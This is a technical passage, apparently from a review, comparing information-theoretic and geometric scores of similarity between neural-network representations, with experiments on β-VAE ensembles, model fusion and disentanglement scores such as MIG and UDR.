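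Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test that deliberately creates unusual inputs. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the first network represents the noise almost exactly as it represents the image. They train the stitch to reproduce the second network's own responses to these artificial inputs, then test it on real images. If the second network relies on details that the first ignores, it responds differently to the artificial input and the original image, and the stitch learns the wrong match. Under this test, networks that rely on different cues no longer appear misleadingly similar. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) were also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

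### Which representation contains the other

NMI and VI are symmetric, so neither can show whether one representation contains the other. For hard partitions, the two conditional entropies that add up to VI can show this. In the earlier example of eight photographs, the four pairs and the single group of all eight had the same VI from the division into animals and vehicles. The conditional entropies differ, because the pairs add 1 bit to that division and lose nothing, while the single group loses 1 bit and adds nothing.

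The extended VI is the sum of two halves, I(U;U′) − I(U;V) and I(V;V′) − I(U;V). These are harder to interpret for noisy encoders because either half can be negative, and a negative number of bits cannot be the information that one side has and the other lacks. For example, when the earlier code that shows one of four items half the time and a blank otherwise is compared with the full labelling, the halves are 1 bit and −0.5 bits.

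*Information imbalance*, which Glielmo and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a directional score that also works on deterministic networks. It uses the order of distances between inputs, so it can distinguish between two networks even if both keep every input distinct. To calculate the imbalance from space A to space B, a researcher takes each input in turn, finds its nearest neighbour in A, and checks how that neighbour ranks among all the other inputs by distance in B. For N inputs,

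Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) × the average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A.

If nearest neighbours in A are also very close in B, the result is near 0. If the two spaces are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the result is about 1.

Suppose A represents the colour and size of objects, while B represents only their colour. Objects that are close in A have similar colours, so they are also close in B, but objects that are close in B may have very different sizes and so be far apart in A. Δ(A→B) is therefore lower than Δ(B→A), and A counts as more informative.

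The drawback is that the score again depends on geometry. Rotation and uniform scaling do not affect it, but stretching a single axis can change which inputs are neighbours. It has a mathematical link to information but is not measured in bits. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) use a lower bound on the imbalance that falls as closeness in A becomes more informative about distances in B. In two simple Gaussian models, they found that the bound was accurate when the spaces were nearly equivalent, but for unrelated spaces it was about 0.74 while the imbalance was 1.

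Umar and colleagues used the score to study how wrong labels affect what networks learn. They trained networks of different widths on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, after replacing the labels of some training images with random ones. In narrow networks, the representations learned from noisy labels predicted those learned from clean labels better than the reverse, so they were slightly more informative by this measure. In very wide networks, the two were about equally informative. More informative representations did not always come with better accuracy, since label noise in narrow networks reduced errors on the digits but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

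*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared four large vision models on 10,000 images. The late layers of DINOv2, which was trained without human labels, were hard to predict from the other models. DINOv2's late layer predicted the layers of ViT, a classifier, with an imbalance of 0.4 or less (lower means better prediction), compared with about 0.6 in the other direction. For iGPT, which was trained to predict the next pixel, the imbalance was 0.6 or less from DINOv2's late layer but reached 0.92 in the other direction.

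The likely reason is that DINOv2's late layers group images both by meaning and by simple visual properties such as colour and texture. ViT's late layers lose much of the grouping by visual properties, while iGPT groups images only weakly by meaning at any depth. This explanation does not fit ConvNeXt. Like ViT, it is a classifier that loses much of the grouping by visual properties, yet its imbalance with DINOv2's late layer was about 0.5 in both directions.

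## Controlled tests on representations with known content

Nobody knows in advance how similar two trained networks such as DINOv2 and ViT should be, so comparing them cannot show whether a similarity score works. Murphy and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on representations whose content they knew. In the first, they built the latent spaces by hand. In the second, they trained small models that could not represent their data properly, and used NMI and VI to combine them into a better representation.

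### Nine latent spaces for 64 items

The dataset in the first experiment has 64 items, or 6 bits of entropy. Murphy and colleagues gave each item a posterior in each of nine latent spaces, some with one dimension and some with two. Each space transmits different information about the items.

To judge the scores, they needed a measure of similarity that was not derived from any of those scores. For each space, they trained a classifier to identify an item from one point drawn from its posterior, then averaged the classifier's output probabilities over many draws. Where posteriors overlap, the classifier divides its probability between several items. In the earlier example of inputs a and b, with bell curves two standard deviations apart, an ideal classifier assigns b an average probability of 22% when given draws from a.

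Two spaces are similar by this measure if their classifiers confuse the same items to the same degree. Murphy and colleagues measured the difference with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the average KL divergence of two probability distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical outputs and 1 bit for outputs that have no item in common. The classifiers' average outputs also closely matched the fingerprints, the matrices of overlaps between posteriors, which supports using fingerprints to summarise what a space transmits.

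This yardstick favours NMI and VI over geometric scores. With equally likely items, an ideal classifier that sees the point u gives item j the probability p(u|xⱼ) / Σₖ p(u|xₖ). Any smooth, reversible distortion of the space leaves this ratio unchanged, as it does NMI and VI. A classifier restricted to straight boundaries would depend on how the items are arranged in the space, and might agree better with geometric scores. The test therefore shows how well each score tracks what a flexible network could distinguish, which is what Murphy and colleagues wanted to measure.

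Nine spaces form 36 pairs. Murphy and colleagues compared how each method ranked these pairs by similarity. Alongside NMI and VI, they tested linear and nonlinear CKA, a version of CKA computed from the fingerprints, and the stochastic shape metric.

### How stochastic shape metrics work

Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, treat two representations as having the same shape if a rotation can turn one into the other. Their method measures the distance between each input's posteriors in the two spaces, averages the squared distances over all inputs, and takes the square root. It then searches for the rotation of one space that minimises this result. A researcher can restrict the search to permutations, which only relabel the dimensions.

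The distance between two posteriors is usually the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. For two bell curves in one dimension, its square is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

In more dimensions, the second term also compares the shape and direction of the spread. Duong and colleagues multiply the first term by an adjustable weight α and the second by 2 − α. The metric depends only on the centres at α = 2 and only on the spread at α = 0. Murphy and colleagues used α = 1, which weights both terms equally. If the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, the researcher must first map them to a common number, for instance by keeping only the main directions of variation.

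Unlike the extended VI, the shape distance is a true metric that satisfies the triangle inequality. It is also sensitive to differences that do not affect the information. For example, if one encoder places inputs a and b at 0 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another places them at the same points with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shape distance is 0.9. The first encoder transmits 0.486 bits and the second practically the whole bit, and the VI between them is 0.28 bits. Moving b to 20 in both spaces leaves the shape distance at 0.9 but reduces VI to practically zero, because both encoders then separate the inputs almost perfectly.

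Duong and colleagues tested their metric against CKA and RSA on 99 artificial networks, each with two neurons and five inputs. The centres of the five posteriors lay along a diagonal line and were the same in every network. The noise varied over a grid of nine scales and eleven correlations between the neurons. After rotating each network at random, they used their metric to compute the distance between every pair of networks and drew a map from these distances. With α = 1, the map recovered the grid. CKA and RSA failed because they used only the centres, which were identical up to rotation.

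NMI and VI would not recover this grid either. If a network's five posteriors share the same noise, with variance s² for each neuron and correlation ρ, only the noise along the line of centres, which has variance s²(1 + ρ), makes inputs hard to tell apart. This variance is 1.5 both for a network with s² = 1 and ρ = 0.5 and for one with s² = 3 and ρ = −0.5, so their NMI is 1 and their VI is 0. The shape metric separates them because the second network's noise has three times the standard deviation across the line. Each team thus tested for the kind of difference its own method measures. Noise across the line matters to a neuroscientist studying how neurons vary together, but not to a later network that only needs to identify the input.

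The shape metric is practical for large collections of models. Duong and colleagues applied it to 1,800 VAEs trained on dSprites, which form more than 1.6 million pairs. There were six VAE variants, each trained with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points. Duong and colleagues could often identify a model's variant and penalty strength from its nearest neighbours, more accurately when the metric included the spread as well as the centres. They could also identify its random starting point, which they take as a sign that features learned on this dataset may be of limited use for interpretation.

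### CKA computed from overlaps

Where linear CKA uses tables of inner products, the nonlinear version usually uses a similarity that falls off with distance along a bell curve. Murphy and colleagues replaced these tables with the fingerprints. Let A and B be the fingerprints of the two spaces, and let Ã and B̃ be the same matrices after subtracting the mean of each row and each column. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ ÃᵢⱼB̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Ãᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ B̃ᵢⱼ²).

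This resembles standard nonlinear CKA. If every posterior has the same standard deviation σ in every channel, the overlap between two of them is exp(−d²/8σ²), where d is the distance between their centres. This is the usual Gaussian kernel with a width of 2σ. In standard nonlinear CKA the researcher chooses the width, but here the encoder's noise sets it, so it can vary from input to input.

### Which scores agreed

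VI ranked the pairs of spaces much as the classifiers did, while NMI agreed with the overlap version of CKA. This is probably because VI and the classifiers' ranking both depend on how much information a space transmits, whereas NMI and CKA normalise by that amount. The table illustrates the difference by comparing a full labelling of four items with the earlier code that sometimes replaces an item with a blank.

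| Chance of showing the item | Difference between ideal classifiers, bits | VI, bits | NMI | CKA from overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.62 | 1 | 1 |

As blanks become more common, the classifier for the code becomes less certain and its outputs move further from those of the classifier for the full labelling. VI also rises, while NMI stays at 1. CKA stays at 1 too, because blanks raise the overlap between every pair of items equally, and subtracting the means removes that increase. VI is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to know whether a later network would behave the same way. A researcher who wants to know whether two encoders encode the same distinctions, however faintly, has reason to prefer NMI or CKA.

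Because NMI and CKA agree, the comparison may not need information theory. Like NMI and VI, CKA computed from fingerprints is unaffected by smooth, reversible distortions of a latent space and can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions. CKA also stays between 0 and 1 because each overlap is the inner product of two functions, √p(u|xᵢ) and √p(u|xⱼ). The extended NMI can exceed 1, and it reaches 1.66 for the dark-and-light encoders. CKA is 1 for these encoders, so it still fails to tell them apart.

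The two scores can differ widely in other cases. When a partition of 64 items into two equal halves is compared with one that gives every item its own group, NMI is 1/√6 = 0.41, because the first partition carries 1 bit and the second carries 6. CKA computed from overlaps is 1/√63 = 0.13. With eight groups of eight, the scores are 0.71 and 0.33. CKA falls faster because it depends on the number of groups, while NMI depends on the logarithm of that number. For ranking spaces with similar levels of detail, overlap CKA may be an adequate and simpler substitute. Information theory is still needed to state a result in bits and to compute VI, which came closer to the classifiers' judgement than a normalised score is designed to.

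Nine spaces is a small sample for choosing between methods. The 36 pairs are not independent, since each space appears in eight of them, and another team might have designed spaces that favoured a different score. The small dataset also made estimation easy, because a fingerprint can include all 64 items, so the saturation that affects fingerprints of larger datasets cannot occur.

### Models that cannot represent a circle

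In the second experiment, Murphy and colleagues trained 250 β-VAEs on points drawn from a circle. Position on the circle could represent any cyclic factor, such as an object's hue. Each model received a point's two coordinates and had to reconstruct them from a one-dimensional latent space. The encoder and decoder each had two layers of 256 neurons, and β was 0.03, so the penalty on transmitted information was light.

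No continuous encoder can give every point on a circle its own position on a line. As the input goes once round the circle, the encoder's output must end where it began, so it passes through each value between its lowest and highest at least twice. The model must therefore either merge different points or break the circle somewhere and send neighbouring points to distant positions. *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* (Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues, 2018) describes the general problem, which is that no continuous and reversible map can send data with a hole, such as a circle, onto the solid blob that a VAE's standard prior favours.

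One break would be enough, but most of the models had two. Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, explain how such flaws can survive training. They studied VAEs whose latent space is a circle, so that a perfect code exists. Their encoder first maps each image to a point in the plane and then moves that point onto the circle. If the images of a rotating object trace a figure of eight in the plane, they end up on the circle as two separate arcs in the wrong order. They prove that gradual changes to the network cannot correct the order unless two different images share a latent point along the way. The decoder would then produce the same output for both images, which would raise the reconstruction error. None of the 15 ordinary VAEs they trained on a rotating L-shaped block with β = 1 learned a smooth code, while all 15 trained on a rotating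 teapot with β = 4 did.

The same reasoning applies to a line. A model with two breaks may have mapped the two halves of the circle end to end, with one half reversed. Repairing one of the breaks would mean turning that half round, and its points would have to pass through one another.

### Fusing the models

Murphy and colleagues then tried to recover the circle by combining flawed models. Strehl and Ghosh had used NMI to merge several hard partitions into one consensus, and this experiment extends their idea to continuous latent spaces. It had four steps:

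1. Choose 200 evenly spaced points on the circle and compute their fingerprint in every model of the ensemble.
2. Give each of the 200 points an adjustable posterior in a new two-dimensional space, with a centre and a spread along each axis.
3. Compute the fingerprint of the new space and its average similarity to the ensemble.
4. Move the centres and change the spreads slightly to increase this average, and repeat steps 3 and 4, for 20,000 rounds in all.

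The similarity was either NMI or exp(−VI), which is 1 when the fingerprints match and approaches 0 as they diverge. The procedure changes only 800 numbers, four for each point.

Murphy and colleagues used a measure of continuity, introduced by Falorsi and colleagues and refined by Esmaeili and colleagues, to check whether the new space had recovered the circle. For each pair of neighbouring points on the circle, it divides their distance in the latent space by their distance in the data. The score is the largest of these ratios divided by their 90th percentile, so it is 1 if all the ratios are equal and 50 if most are 1 but one break has a ratio of 50. Falorsi and colleagues only tested whether the largest ratio exceeded a chosen limit, while Esmaeili and colleagues reported the ratio itself and counted an encoder as smooth below 10. Murphy and colleagues replaced the straight-line distance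 between centres with −log BC, where BC is the overlap of the two posteriors, so the limit of 10 does not carry over directly.

Continuity improved as the ensemble grew, with both NMI and VI, and the posteriors came closer to forming a ring. This is expected if the breaks fall in different places in different models. In an ensemble of five, a break in one model separates two neighbouring points in a fifth of the ensemble. In an ensemble of fifty, a typical break affects one or two models (2–4%), and the others keep the neighbours together.

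### Why raw mutual information scattered the points

Murphy and colleagues repeated the procedure with plain mutual information as the similarity measure. The 200 points scattered across the new space until almost none of their posteriors overlapped, and they no longer formed a circle.

The new space U cannot share more information with a model V than V transmits about the input, so I(U;V) ≤ I(X;V). U reaches this maximum for every model if it separates all 200 points, and it then transmits log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. Once the points no longer overlap, their arrangement does not affect I(U;V), so maximising it does not keep neighbours on the circle close together. Mutual information has the same fault with hard partitions, where it gives the maximum score to a partition that puts every item in its own group.

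NMI and VI both penalise surplus information. Suppose a model distinguishes only the two halves of the circle, which takes 1 bit. A new space that makes only the same distinction shares 1 bit with the model, so NMI is 1 and VI is 0. A space that separates all 200 points, which takes 7.64 bits, also shares 1 bit with the model, but NMI is only 1/√7.64 = 0.36 and VI is 6.64 bits. To score well, the new space must keep points overlapping where the models do, and those overlaps show which points are neighbours.

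### What the circle leaves untested

The continuity measure checks whether neighbouring points stay close, but it can miss distant points being mapped to the same place. If an encoder kept only each point's horizontal position on the circle, the upper and lower halves would coincide, yet neighbours would stay close and, with equal spreads, the score would be about 1.03, which is almost perfect. The fused spaces did form rings, but the score alone would not have established this.

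Murphy and colleagues suggest that fusing several models that train quickly might replace training one that takes much longer. On their computer, a single run of one recent method took more than five hours, enough time to train ten simpler β-VAEs. The circle experiment does not test this suggestion, because it does not compare the fused space with a VAE that has two latent dimensions, and the individual models failed mainly because they had only one. Fusion also produces posteriors for the 200 chosen points but no encoder for new ones, so using the result on other data would require training another network.

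The method's success also depends on the models making different mistakes. Murphy and colleagues note that the breaks may not fall at random. On a circle, no position is special, so different starting weights can easily put the breaks in different places. Ordinary photographs lack this symmetry. If most models in an ensemble broke a factor at the same point, the fused space would tend to reproduce the break.

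## Ensembles of small image models: single dimensions and whole latent spaces

Murphy and colleagues also applied the scores to ensembles of image models. They compared single channels to see whether separately trained models divide the information in a dataset the same way, and whole latent spaces to see whether the models carry the same information overall.

### Disentanglement and the limits of unlabelled data

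The comparison of channels comes from research on disentanglement, which aims to give a separate channel to each factor of variation, such as a car's colour or the direction it faces. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of disentanglement.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no training method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. If two or more independent hidden factors generate the images, infinitely many other sets of variables have exactly the same distribution and could have generated the same images, but every variable in those sets depends on all the original factors.

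For example, let a and b be independent factors that each follow a standard bell curve. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell whether a and b or the two mixtures produced them, so a method that separates one pair must mix up the other. The same method of mixing works for factors with other distributions if we first reshape each factor into a bell curve, then reshape the mixtures to restore the original distributions.

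*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, points out that disentanglement may still be possible in practice. Real data may have structure that favours one set of factors, but the model must also favour that set.

β-VAEs do have such a preference. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, trace it to the independent noise that the encoder adds to each channel. Suppose that moving an object by one unit changes the image by 16, measured in squared pixel differences, that enlarging it by one unit changes the image by 1, and that the two changes affect different pixels. If each factor has its own channel, noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ adds an average reconstruction error of 16σ₁² + σ₂². When the noise is small, the model's penalty for transmitting information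 depends on the noise almost entirely through the product σ₁σ₂. For a fixed product s, the lowest possible error is 8s. If the channels instead hold the two mixtures from the previous example, each channel changes the image by 8.5 and the lowest error is 17s, so training favours one factor per channel. If both factors changed the image equally, both arrangements would cost the same and this preference would disappear.

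β-VAEs therefore tend to align their channels with the directions that change the pixels most around each image. These often match the factors in standard datasets, but they need not. Zietlow and colleagues altered every image in dSprites and in a similar dataset of three-dimensional scenes slightly, without changing the underlying factors. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method that was not a VAE did as well as before.

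Training with the same method and settings can also give different results. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six VAE-based methods on seven datasets, using six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random starting point, so a single trained model is weak evidence of how well its method works.

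### Scores against known factors

Most disentanglement scores compare channels with a list of known factors. The *mutual information gap* (MIG), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced, checks whether a single channel holds each factor. For a factor F,

gap(F) = [I(Z₁;F) − I(Z₂;F)] / H(F),

where Z₁ is the channel with the most information about F and Z₂ is the runner-up. MIG is the average gap over all factors. If a factor has 2 bits of entropy and the two channels hold 1.5 and 0.3 bits about it, the gap is 0.6. If both hold 0.9 bits, the gap is 0, because neither channel stands out. Chen and colleagues subtract the runner-up so that the score penalises both mixed factors and needless copies of the same information.

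To compute the *FactorVAE score*, a researcher holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and notes which channel changes least relative to its usual spread. The score is how accurately a majority vote identifies the fixed factor from that channel.

Researchers still use scores of this kind. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) calculates MIG from the centres of the posteriors and from noisy draws, and finds that the noise lowers it. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) divides the mutual information between a channel and a factor by the factor's entropy, then checks how far each channel concentrates on one factor and each factor in one channel.

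Besides requiring labels, these scores treat one list of factors as correct. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) object that there may be several equally good lists. Colour, for instance, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. If the labels use one system, a model that cleanly separates the factors of the other gets a low score.

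### Agreement between retrained models

Duan and colleagues proposed *Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking* (UDR), a score that needs no labels. They assumed that disentangled models resemble one another, whereas each entangled model mixes the factors in its own way. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' account of β-VAEs, in which training repeatedly finds the same axes, apart from their order and direction.

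To compare two models, UDR measures the similarity between every channel of one and every channel of the other, using either rank correlation or the weights of a sparse linear regression. It ignores channels whose KL penalty is 0.01 or less. For each remaining channel, it multiplies the strongest similarity by its share of the channel's total similarity. A channel with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one with two similarities of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The pair's score is the average over channels, and a model's final score is the median over its comparisons with other models.

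On dSprites and a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, UDR's rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based scores, or 0.60 when it compared models across settings. The label-based scores agreed with each other only slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.67. However, UDR cannot identify one good model in a poor ensemble, and it does not penalise models that leave out some of the factors.

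Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019) use agreement differently in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, which studies generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random codes into images, and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *InfoGAN-CR* also generates pairs of images that share the value of one code, and rewards the generator when another network can identify that code. This encourages each code to have a distinct visible effect.

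Their selection method, *ModelCentrality*, uses one model's codes as labels for another. The first model generates images from known codes, the second encodes them, and the FactorVAE score measures how well the two sets of codes match. The method averages the scores from both directions and picks the model most similar to the rest. Among 76 InfoGAN-CR models trained on dSprites, ModelCentrality chose one with a MIG of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the model chosen by the regression version of UDR. For a group of VAEs, the model UDR chose had a slightly higher MIG, at 0.40 against 0.37.

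Murphy and colleagues object that both methods summarise the agreement between two models in one number. If a model has two channels that recur in every run and several that do not, its score will be mediocre and the two stable channels will go unnoticed. They therefore compare individual channels.

### How the channel comparison works

Each ensemble in their study consists of 50 models with ten channels each, or 500 channels in all. The models differ only in their random starting point. For dSprites, cars3d and smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, Murphy and colleagues used VAEs that Locatello and colleagues had released. The comparison has four steps:

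1. Compute each channel's fingerprint from 1,000 randomly chosen training images.
2. Discard channels that transmit 0.01 bits or less.
3. Compute the NMI between every remaining pair of channels and convert it to a distance, −log NMI.
4. Sort the channels with *OPTICS*, an algorithm that finds dense groups.

OPTICS starts with one channel and repeatedly moves to the unvisited channel that is easiest to reach from those it has visited. Steps within a group of similar channels are short, and the step to a new group is long, so each group appears as a valley in a plot of the step distances. When Murphy and colleagues reorder the table of NMI values to match the order in which OPTICS visited the channels, each group becomes a bright square on the diagonal.

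OPTICS lets the user set how many neighbours a point needs to count as part of a dense region. Murphy and colleagues chose 20 and left the other settings at their defaults, which also makes 20 the minimum size of a group. If each model has at most one copy of a channel, that channel must therefore appear in at least 20 of the 50 models to form a group, so the method would miss one that appears in only ten.

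To represent each group, they select the channel with the highest average similarity to the others. They then vary this channel's value while holding the other channels fixed, and look at how the decoded image changes.

### Recurring channels in dSprites

With β = 4, the channels of β-VAEs trained on dSprites showed little structure, apart from one group that held roughly the same information about the shape's size. With β = 16, fewer channels carried information, but those that did formed clear groups for horizontal position, vertical position and size.

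The stronger penalty made the models more consistent but caused them to retain less information. No group for shape or rotation emerged, which fits the earlier finding by Burgess and colleagues that models with limited capacity represent position and size before shape and rotation. Channels can therefore agree closely even when the models have not captured everything in the images.

InfoGAN-CR models produced recurring channels for shape as well as for position and size. These models do not have posteriors, so Murphy and colleagues approximated them. They encoded an image, generated 256 new images with the same codes but different values for the generator's remaining random inputs, and encoded those. They used the mean and spread of these encodings to define a Gaussian posterior. The spread reflects how reliably the network recovers its own codes, so it is less arbitrary than noise whose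 size an analyst chooses. However, the network does not add this noise when it encodes an image, so the comparison with VAEs is less direct.

### Recurring channels in cars3d

The most surprising result came from cars3d, whose labels give the camera's elevation, its horizontal angle (azimuth) and the car's identity. With β = 16, the ensemble's channels formed seven groups that did not correspond to these labels. Models repeatedly divided the car's identity into the same smaller pieces, which makes sense because identity combines simpler properties such as colour and height. Three of the seven groups also mixed information about the car and the camera's position. Two of the groups that Murphy and colleagues illustrate carry different parts of the information about both pose and colour, while another carries information about colour but not pose.

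Consistency again depended on β. With β = 1 or 2, runs divided the information differently. Similar channels began to form groups at β = 4, and the groups were clear at β = 8 and 16.

Work by Zietlow and colleagues suggests an explanation, although they did not study this result. If a β-VAE follows the directions that change the pixels most around each image, the same mixture of pose and colour could be the most efficient to encode in every run. Retraining the models on slightly altered car images, as Zietlow and colleagues did with dSprites, would test this. If the groups changed while the three labelled factors stayed the same, the recurring mixtures would reflect pixel details.

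### What the label-based scores miss

A small example shows why a score such as MIG cannot detect the pattern in cars3d. Suppose each image has two independent yes-or-no properties of pose, p₁ and p₂, and six of the object, o₁ to o₆. The labels treat pose as one factor with 2 bits and the object as another with 6 bits. Four models each have four channels:

| Model | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
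|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p₁, o₁ | p₂, o₂ | o₃ | o₄ |
| B | p₁, o₁ | p₂, o₂ | o₃ | o₄ |
| C | p₁, o₃ | p₂, o₅ | o₁ | o₆ |
| D | p₁, o₆ | p₂, o₄ | o₂ | o₅ |

In every model, channels 1 and 2 each carry 1 bit about pose, and each of the four channels carries 1 bit about the object. No single channel carries the most information about either factor, so all four models have a MIG of 0. Yet A and B divide the information identically, with an NMI of 1 between matching channels, while channel 1 of A has an NMI of only 0.5 with channel 1 of C or D. MIG misses this difference because it depends only on how much information each channel carries about each labelled factor, not on whether two channels carry the same part of it.

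Murphy and colleagues observed this in the cars3d models with β = 1 and 2. The channels shared fairly similar amounts of information with the three labels across runs, but the channels themselves did not match. UDR and ModelCentrality compare models directly and could detect some of the agreement at higher β. Duan and colleagues applied UDR to cars3d because its labels were poor, and found that a high-ranked model looked much better disentangled than a low-ranked one. But neither method shows which channels recur or what they contain.

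UDR also relies on two channels for the same factor rising and falling together, or in opposite directions. Azimuth is circular, and two models may cut the circle at different points. Their channels could then have a weak rank correlation but a high NMI, because they carry nearly the same information.

The recurring channels in cars3d are still not disentangled in the usual sense. A channel that always mixes pose and colour may be awkward for a person to interpret or for a later network to use.

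### Other training methods and datasets

To find out whether other methods divide the car images in the same way, Murphy and colleagues compared the seven representative channels with those of two VAE variants, the β-TCVAE and the FactorVAE. Chen and colleagues derived the β-TCVAE by splitting the average KL penalty of a VAE into three parts:

average KL = information about the input + total correlation + departure of each channel from the prior.

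The *total correlation* measures how far the channels are from being statistically independent across the dataset. A β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β, whereas a β-VAE multiplies all three parts and so also penalises the information more heavily. A FactorVAE also adds a penalty on total correlation, but uses an extra network to estimate it.

Most of the pieces that the β-VAEs had found were recognisable in both variants. However, the β-VAEs combined the car's colour and its window tint in one channel, while the other methods gave each its own channel. FactorVAE channels also carried less information about azimuth in several cases.

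This similarity would be stronger evidence if the three methods were unrelated. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE penalise the same quantity, and Locatello and colleagues gave all their models the same network design, optimiser and number of channels. The recurring pieces could therefore depend on choices the three methods share. InfoGAN-CR is a different kind of model, but Murphy and colleagues tested it only on dSprites.

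They also trained β-VAEs on two datasets that are not complete grids of known factors. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, many models learned a channel that separates shoes from clothing. On CelebA, a channel for background colour recurred very consistently. The models divided the rest of the information less consistently in both datasets.

CelebA shows why it helps to compare channels instead of whole models. Suppose two of a model's six channels have a similarity of 0.9 with their counterparts in other runs and the other four have a similarity of 0.2. The average is 0.43, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement in every channel. The background channel also shows that a model may learn a feature consistently because it changes many pixels, even if people looking at portraits would consider it unimportant.

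Murphy and colleagues published their method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and no later study appears to have applied it or repeated these experiments. Repeating the experiments would be fairly easy, since the code and many of the trained models are public.

### Comparing whole latent spaces

Two models can divide information differently among their channels and still carry the same information overall. To check for this, Murphy and colleagues compared the full ten-dimensional latent spaces of five models per setting, across several VAE methods with six settings each.

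On cars3d, most spaces identified every image, so their agreement was automatic. This problem can also occur with other datasets and larger latent spaces. In October 2026, Hayashi reported in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* that six VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST transmitted within 0.01 nats of the maximum possible information for their dataset.

Hayashi also trained 240 VAEs on four datasets, with 16 to 64 channels. For those trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the average KL penalty was between 2.9 and 9.7 nats below the entropy of the dataset. The penalty is an upper bound on the information transmitted, so none of these models could identify every image. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty exceeded the entropy by up to 20 nats. The number of channels did not determine whether a model's penalty was above or below the entropy.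 Researchers can find the penalty in any VAE's training records and, if it is below the entropy, rule out saturation before comparing models. A penalty above the entropy does not prove saturation, so in that case they need a direct estimate of the information transmitted.

Even below saturation, the amount of information two spaces carry limits how much they can differ. Together they cannot carry more than the entropy of the dataset, H(X). If each carries a share r of that entropy, with r above one half, they have at least (2r − 1)H(X) in common. Two draws from one encoder share at most rH(X), so NMI cannot be lower than (2r − 1)/r. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for VI.

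| Share of the dataset's entropy in each space | Lowest possible NMI | Highest possible VI, as a share of the dataset's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 20% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

For example, if a dataset has ten independent yes-or-no properties and each space records eight of them, any two spaces must share at least six, so their NMI can't be lower than 0.75.

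These limits matter for smallNORB, where no model carried more than about 80% of the dataset's entropy. A high NMI is partly guaranteed for models near 80%, so the results for stronger penalties are more informative. As β increased, β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs carried considerably less information, which left more room for disagreement. The models in each ensemble still remained fairly consistent, which suggests that they had discarded much the same information.

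DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between channels in the posterior centres, showed the opposite pattern. When Murphy and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty, the amount of information in the ensembles hardly changed, but the agreement between runs varied strongly.

A possible reason is that β-VAEs are penalised for every bit they transmit. This favours dropping the least useful distinctions, which are likely to be the same ones in every run. The correlation penalty in DIP-VAE-I does not directly favour keeping one distinction over another. DIP-VAE-I is also the only method Duan and colleagues studied for which they did not expect the theory of preferred axes to hold. But that theory concerns the arrangement of channels, and rotating a whole latent space does not change its information, so the theory cannot by itself explain this result.

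### Agreement during training

Murphy and colleagues also followed five β-VAEs per dataset through training on cars3d, smallNORB and CelebA. In each case, agreement dropped at about the time the amount of information rose sharply. Afterwards, all the models carried nearly the same information until the end of training.

Part of this pattern follows from the limits in the table. At the start, the models transmit almost no information, so VI must be close to zero. The maximum possible VI grows as the models transmit more, and peaks when each carries half of the dataset's entropy. It then falls, reaching zero if the models learn to identify every image, as most of those trained on cars3d do.

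The limits allow a drop in agreement but do not require one. If every run learned the same distinctions at the same time, VI would stay near zero throughout. The drop therefore suggests that the models learn some distinctions in different orders or at different speeds, even if they later converge. With only five models per dataset, it is hard to know how typical the timing is.

### Choosing between NMI and VI

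Murphy and colleagues found that NMI was better at detecting similar channels, whereas VI usually revealed more about differences between whole latent spaces. They also plotted the two scores against each other for the channel pairs in their ensembles. In some regions of the plot, VI was almost constant while NMI varied widely, and in others the reverse was true, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

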